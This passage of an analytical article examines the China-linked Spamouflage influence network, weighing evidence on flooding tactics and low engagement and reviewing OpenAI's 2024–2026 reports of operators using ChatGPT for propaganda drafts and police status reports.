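This matches the Clemson University researchers' view that Spamouflage is a tool for suppressing critics. But in *The 5-year Spam*, Warren, Linvill and colleagues agreed with Meta that the network drew little response, describing organic engagement as extremely low. In ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026), Darren Linvill still saw "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation" but thought it had been more effective at suppressing information.

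He and his Clemson colleague Patrick Warren set out the theory behind this view in a separate paper. Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Paths to Influence*, treat an influence operation as an attempt to change the prominence of an idea. In their model, ideas on a topic compete for attention, and each one's prominence is its share of the total:

prominence of an idea = strength of that idea ÷ combined strength of all the ideas on the topic

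An operator can therefore make an idea less prominent by weakening it or by strengthening its competitors. The operator in the model cares about prominence and costs, and gets no separate benefit from likes or shares.

Suppose activists have written 1,000 posts under a hashtag, and an operator adds 9,000 about sports cars. If every post counts equally, the activists' share falls from 100% to 10%.

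The weak point is the assumption that every post counts equally. If a platform lists the newest posts first, the spam will push the activists' posts down the page, but if it ranks posts by popularity, posts that everyone ignores should sink and the activists' posts may stay at the top. Low engagement could therefore make flooding less effective on some platforms, though it doesn't refute the flooding theory. The model has a term for how much an operator's effort changes an idea's strength, but Linvill and Warren did not measure that effect for Spamouflage.

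*The 5-year Spam* combined 14 earlier reports from four institutions, including three that Nimmo had co-written at Graphika, with new observations of three campaigns. It charted 13 tactics and the network's main topics over about five years, and found that the operators kept adding topics and tactics and almost never dropped any. The paper contains no before-and-after comparison of search results or of the audience for genuine posts.

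Warren and colleagues found that Twitter accounts used one Chinese hashtag at least 69,803 times between August 18 and 31, 2022, or nearly 5,000 times a day. The hashtag urged Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, to surrender. The researchers thought that the accounts were overwhelmingly, and perhaps exclusively, part of the network. The count is good evidence that the network posted heavily, but poor evidence that it drowned anyone out, because hardly anyone else was using the hashtag.

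#GenocideGames is a better test. Human-rights activists used this hashtag before the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics to draw attention to China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang. Accounts linked to China then posted it tens of thousands of times on unrelated subjects, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that Linvill and Warren cite. Here there was a real conversation to bury. Linvill told CNN that the spam had reduced views of the activists' posts, but the CNN article gives no figure for the reduction.

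In a few other cases, the effect was easier to see. Warren and colleagues cite Albert Zhang, a researcher at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who observed in October 2022 that accounts had been spamming the phrase "Chinese transnational policing" after Safeguard Defenders published its report on overseas police stations. Zhang said that Twitter responded by banning the phrase, which also stopped people from discussing the report. If he was right, the operators got Twitter's own defenses to suppress the discussion. However, this claim rests only on his Twitter thread.

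Jiajun Qiu, a Chinese academic who fled to the United States and runs a pro-democracy YouTube channel, showed CNN that searching for his name on X sometimes brought up dozens of accounts with his name and photograph. Linvill attributed them to Spamouflage and said they were meant to stop people from finding Qiu's real account.

In the complaint, prosecutors allege that members of the 912 group drowned out an online meeting about countering communism with loud music, screams and threats, a kind of disruption that an engagement count would not capture. Chen Pokong, an activist in New York, told O'Sullivan and colleagues that he had hosted one of the meetings in the case, in January 2021, and that the disruption ended with his removal from his own event.

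These cases make the flooding theory plausible, and Meta's finding of "high volume, low reach" is consistent with it. But volume alone does not prove it, because much Chinese-language spam is unrelated to politics. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) examined about 495 million posts by 734,173 Chinese-language accounts on X between May 2024 and March 2026. Within posts that X had classified as Japanese, it looked for wording that several accounts had posted and at least one had repeated. The content it found was overwhelmingly non-political.

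They were not specifically studying Spamouflage, and their sample does not represent all Chinese-language posts on X. Still, commercial spam can bury a critic's posts as well as political spam can. An investigator who finds a dissident's name surrounded by spam has to establish who put it there before calling it censorship.

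## What OpenAI found in ChatGPT accounts, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI could search social media for the words that operators had typed into ChatGPT. But it could see only what they brought to ChatGPT, and they did much of their work elsewhere.

### The 2024 case

In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had banned a small number of ChatGPT accounts belonging to the network. OpenAI's *Operation "Spamouflage"* (2024) describes operators who generated text mostly in Chinese, and some in English, Japanese and Korean. In late 2023 they produced articles accusing Japan of polluting the Pacific with wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant. OpenAI found these articles on Medium, Blogspot and a Japanese blogging site.

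The operators also used ChatGPT for office work, such as summarizing posts by critics of the Chinese government and finding out how to apply for developer accounts on social media. One researched camera lenses, and another had ChatGPT complete what looked like a test assignment for Communist Party members.

In a few prompts, users asked ChatGPT for positive comments in Chinese about a visit to Uzbekistan by China's minister of public security. This theme was new for Spamouflage, and it interested OpenAI because the FBI had attributed some of the network's earlier activity to the Ministry of Public Security. Praise for the minister is weak evidence of who employed the writers, but it was an odd subject to choose for winning over foreigners.

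In 2023 the operators used ChatGPT to debug the code that controlled the appearance of revealscum.com, a WordPress site. The site published personal information about Chinese people abroad who had criticized their government, and denounced them as traitors. OpenAI's models did not write any of that content.

In April 2024 the operators used ChatGPT to generate a series of English comments criticizing Cai Xia, a dissident who used to teach at the Communist Party's Central Party School. One X account posted the first comment, and a cluster of other accounts posted the rest as replies. Readers might have assumed that people were discussing the post, but all ten replies came from accounts using the network's generated text. OpenAI could learn this from its own records, while Graphika would have had to infer it from the accounts' behavior.

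AI-generated text made up a minority of the network's output. Many of the X and Medium accounts posted more material that people had apparently written, in unidiomatic English, before and after the AI-generated posts. OpenAI found no post or account with high engagement from real people, and in some cases the only views came from its own investigators. It rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale.

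### Writing posts and finding readers

OpenAI published the case alongside four others, from Russia, Iran and Israel, and rated none of the five above Category Two. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) reported that the networks were producing more, but real people were not responding more.

In Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations*, Nimmo said that AI could increase an operation's volume and improve its translations, but did not give operators a credible way to put posts in front of people. They still had "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it".

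OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian operation that provides better evidence for this. An operator generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most-viewed, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views. The least-viewed, from an account with 827 followers, had 57.

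Since the same model wrote all six tweets, the use of AI cannot explain the difference in views. OpenAI thought follower counts were the more likely cause. They may not fully explain it, because views differed by a factor of about 2,600 and follower counts by a factor of only about 725. The comparison also doesn't show whether tweets written by a person would have done better or worse on the same accounts.

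Nimmo thought the operations still needed watching even though their distribution was weak. "This is not the time for complacency," he told Michigan Public, warning that operations that had failed for years could suddenly break out if nobody was looking for them. In October 2026 OpenAI rated a Russian operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators apparently controlled a front think tank in Latin America whose local employees did not know they were working for Russians. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, so the operation's success also had more to do with distribution than with AI-generated posts.

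### A video with 1.5 million views

About three months after OpenAI's first report, Graphika, where Nimmo no longer worked, reported a partial exception to the pattern of low engagement. *The #Americans* (2024) covers 15 Spamouflage accounts on X and one on TikTok that posed as Americans before the presidential election, along with a fake news outlet that ran accounts on several platforms. By then Graphika attributed Spamouflage to Chinese state-linked actors with high confidence.

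Most of these accounts failed in familiar ways. One posed as an anti-war activist and blamed a three-week silence on a "depression relapse". A supposed journalism student posted the Chinese words for "hydro bill" twice in a row, then deleted them. The operators also started a group on X called "NO WAR", and 11 of its 25 members were among the 15 fake Americans.

The fake news outlet, Harlan Report, did much better. One of its TikTok videos, which mocked President Biden, got 1.5 million views. Its X account posed first as a New York veteran, then as a 29-year-old Trump supporter, and then as a 31-year-old influencer in Florida. Graphika tied the persona to Spamouflage partly through a profile picture, probably AI-generated, that had also appeared in one of the network's videos. The X account had also posted and later deleted a cartoon that the wider network had promoted.

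In Michigan Public's *China is pushing divisive political messages online using fake U.S. voters* (2024), Jack Stubbs, Graphika's chief intelligence officer, called Spamouflage a "high volume, low impact" operation. He said that with so much material, "every now and then a little bit of it will stick", but he did not think this would lead to long-term success.

Even so, the video complicates Nimmo's argument about distribution. TikTok recommends videos to people who do not follow the account, so an operation can sometimes reach an audience there without first building one. AI may not have mattered much, since Harlan Report typically captioned footage from real American news outlets. A view count also does not show whether anyone believed the video or shared it in a new community.

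### The police status reports

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned an account linked to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". The user mainly asked ChatGPT to edit periodic status reports on what they called "cyber special operations", meaning covert online campaigns and harassment aimed at critics and foreign governments. Lyngaas compared the account to a diary in *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*.

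OpenAI later obtained an insider's description of the network's work, which covered far more than the draft posts it had in 2024 but was harder to check. CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* pointed out that the description came from only one account.

In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan combined negative comments with complaints from people posing as foreign residents and attempts to stir up anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on a campaign that closely followed the plan.

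The status report named a hashtag that roughly meant "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found it in posts from late October onward on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, alongside memes about Takaichi and tariffs. In November similar accounts switched to a more idiomatic Japanese version. The rare wording and the timing are good evidence that the campaign existed. OpenAI did not think its own models had produced the posts, and CyberScoop thought the group had probably used a different model to prepare the campaign.

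Hardly anyone saw the posts that OpenAI could find. By November 28, no video on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four views, and its most viewed meme on Pixiv had 108. These figures may undercount the audience because, according to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

### What OpenAI could confirm

Another prompt described a website that published sensitive information about more than 20 dissidents. The user called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The logo of revealscum.com, the site that Spamouflage operators had debugged with ChatGPT in 2023, contained the same phrase.

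This is the clearest link between the user's reports and Spamouflage. Someone could have copied the phrase from the site without having helped to build it, but that seems less likely because the user was preparing internal reports, apparently without knowing that OpenAI would publish them, and the user's unit was also targeting some of Spamouflage's regular victims.

The match supports Meta's 2023 link between the network and people associated with Chinese law enforcement. But OpenAI, like Meta, did not publish the evidence it used to connect its user to law enforcement.

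OpenAI had different amounts of evidence for the user's other claims:

| What the user described | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| A hashtag campaign against Takaichi | The hashtag and matching memes, posted at the right time |
| A website exposing dissidents | revealscum.com, with the same phrase in its logo |
| False reports of a dissident's death, including a fake obituary | A Voice of America article about the same rumors in 2023, and an X account with an obituary that OpenAI could not attribute |
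| An effort to get a dissident's X account restricted and hide it among impostors | A restricted account and many impostors, but no proof of what had led X to restrict it |
| Operators posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | No independent confirmation |
| The use of Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek and Qwen | No independent confirmation |

The staffing figures also come only from the user. According to one draft report, 300 operators in the user's province worked on both Chinese and foreign platforms. Other updates mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere in the country.

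Another update recorded more than 50,000 posts by the user's unit on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or less than 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. Officials have a reason to exaggerate their successes when reporting to superiors, so this low figure is more credible than a high one would be.

People may still have engaged with some of the other 99.7% of posts, since a post with 200 shares would have fallen below the threshold. OpenAI also did not establish who had shared the successful posts. Some may have reached real people, while others may have been shared mostly by the network's own accounts.

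The user described millions of posts on Chinese networks but only tens of thousands on foreign ones. Google's count of Spamouflage activity was higher, so the user's foreign total probably covers only part of the network or a limited period. But if the proportions are roughly right, the work was mostly domestic, and the posts Western companies had been counting since 2019 were a small part of it.

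### Likes, staff and victims

OpenAI drew a different lesson from this case than it had in 2024. Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, wrote in its *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* that anyone still judging China's operations by "likes and retweets" was "missing the point". She proposed looking at institutional capacity instead, because the user's reports described a permanent program with provincial teams and hundreds of staff.

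This helps explain why the network has survived so many takedowns, since a platform can delete thousands of accounts without removing the staff behind them. But capacity is a limited measure of success, because a government can employ hundreds of people to make videos that very few people watch. OpenAI had carefully distinguished effort from effect two years earlier.

Nimmo focused more on the people the operation was trying to silence. He told Lyngaas that this was what modern Chinese "transnational repression" looked like, meaning a government's efforts to intimidate critics abroad. In Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*, he described an "industrialized" attempt to hit critics with "everything, everywhere, all at once".

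The user claimed that some of the critics had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely. OpenAI checked three of the targeted X accounts on November 30, 2025, and all were still active, including that of Li Ying, a dissident known online as Teacher Li. This is evidence that the attempt did not fully succeed. It is much weaker evidence that the harassment did no harm, because people can keep posting while they are frightened for their families. OpenAI wrote that the user's claims "should not be taken lightly", but it could not confirm how many people had gone quiet or why.

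### Data centers and tariffs

On June 10, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two more groups of accounts, both probably from China. Their activity dated from late 2025 and early 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026).

One group wrote in the voices of ordinary Americans, producing comments and comic strips about data centers pushing up electricity bills. OpenAI thought the group's operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The other group produced cartoons attacking US tariffs and technology policy, and instructed ChatGPT to depict Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping. OpenAI connected this group to X accounts that falsely claimed someone had compromised their ChatGPT data.

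OpenAI compared the attacks on its own reputation with a 2022 Spamouflage campaign in which fake accounts criticized the mining company Lynas Rare Earths over a planned plant in Texas and later attacked two North American competitors. In both cases the targets were private companies in industries that Beijing considered strategic.

OpenAI did not attribute either group to Spamouflage, despite the resemblance. The data center group also tried to harass Li Ying, but so many Chinese operations target him that this does little to identify the operators. One account had shared images used by another Chinese operation, but OpenAI considered that insufficient to connect the two.

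The tariff and data center campaigns had little impact, and OpenAI found little authentic engagement with either. It gave its Category One rating at the end of its account of the tariff campaign, saying the activity had stayed on one platform. It did not rate the data center campaign separately, although it wrote that those posts had appeared on multiple platforms, which would normally mean Category Two.

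OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the subject because it needs data centers. The Next Web (2026) argued that presenting opposition to them as partly foreign served the company's agenda, even though the campaign was small and ineffective. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) objected that OpenAI had treated rising electricity prices as something the fake accounts merely "claimed". TechSpot cited a Bloomberg analysis that found increases of up to 267% in areas near data centers.

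Nimmo acknowledged that the operators had joined "a genuine pre-existing domestic debate", according to *OpenAI Suspects China-Linked Campaign Tried to Sway Data Center Debate* (2026). He also said OpenAI had no evidence that the operators had changed public opinion on a wide scale (Nickel, Khorram and Wendler, *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, 2026). Both statements are more credible because they work against OpenAI's commercial interest.

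Some supporters of data centers were making much larger claims. Brumfiel (2026), in *The theory taking the rich by storm*, found wealthy investors alleging, with little direct evidence, that China was paying local activists. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, described how the investor Kevin O'Leary called protest organizers in Utah proxies for the Chinese government, then admitted that he had no evidence. OpenAI's findings do not support such accusations. It found fake accounts that were posting to almost nobody, and it found no payments to protesters. Darren Linvill, whose team at Clemson also looked for coordinated Chinese efforts on the issue, was quoted in The Next Web as saying, "We haven't found much."
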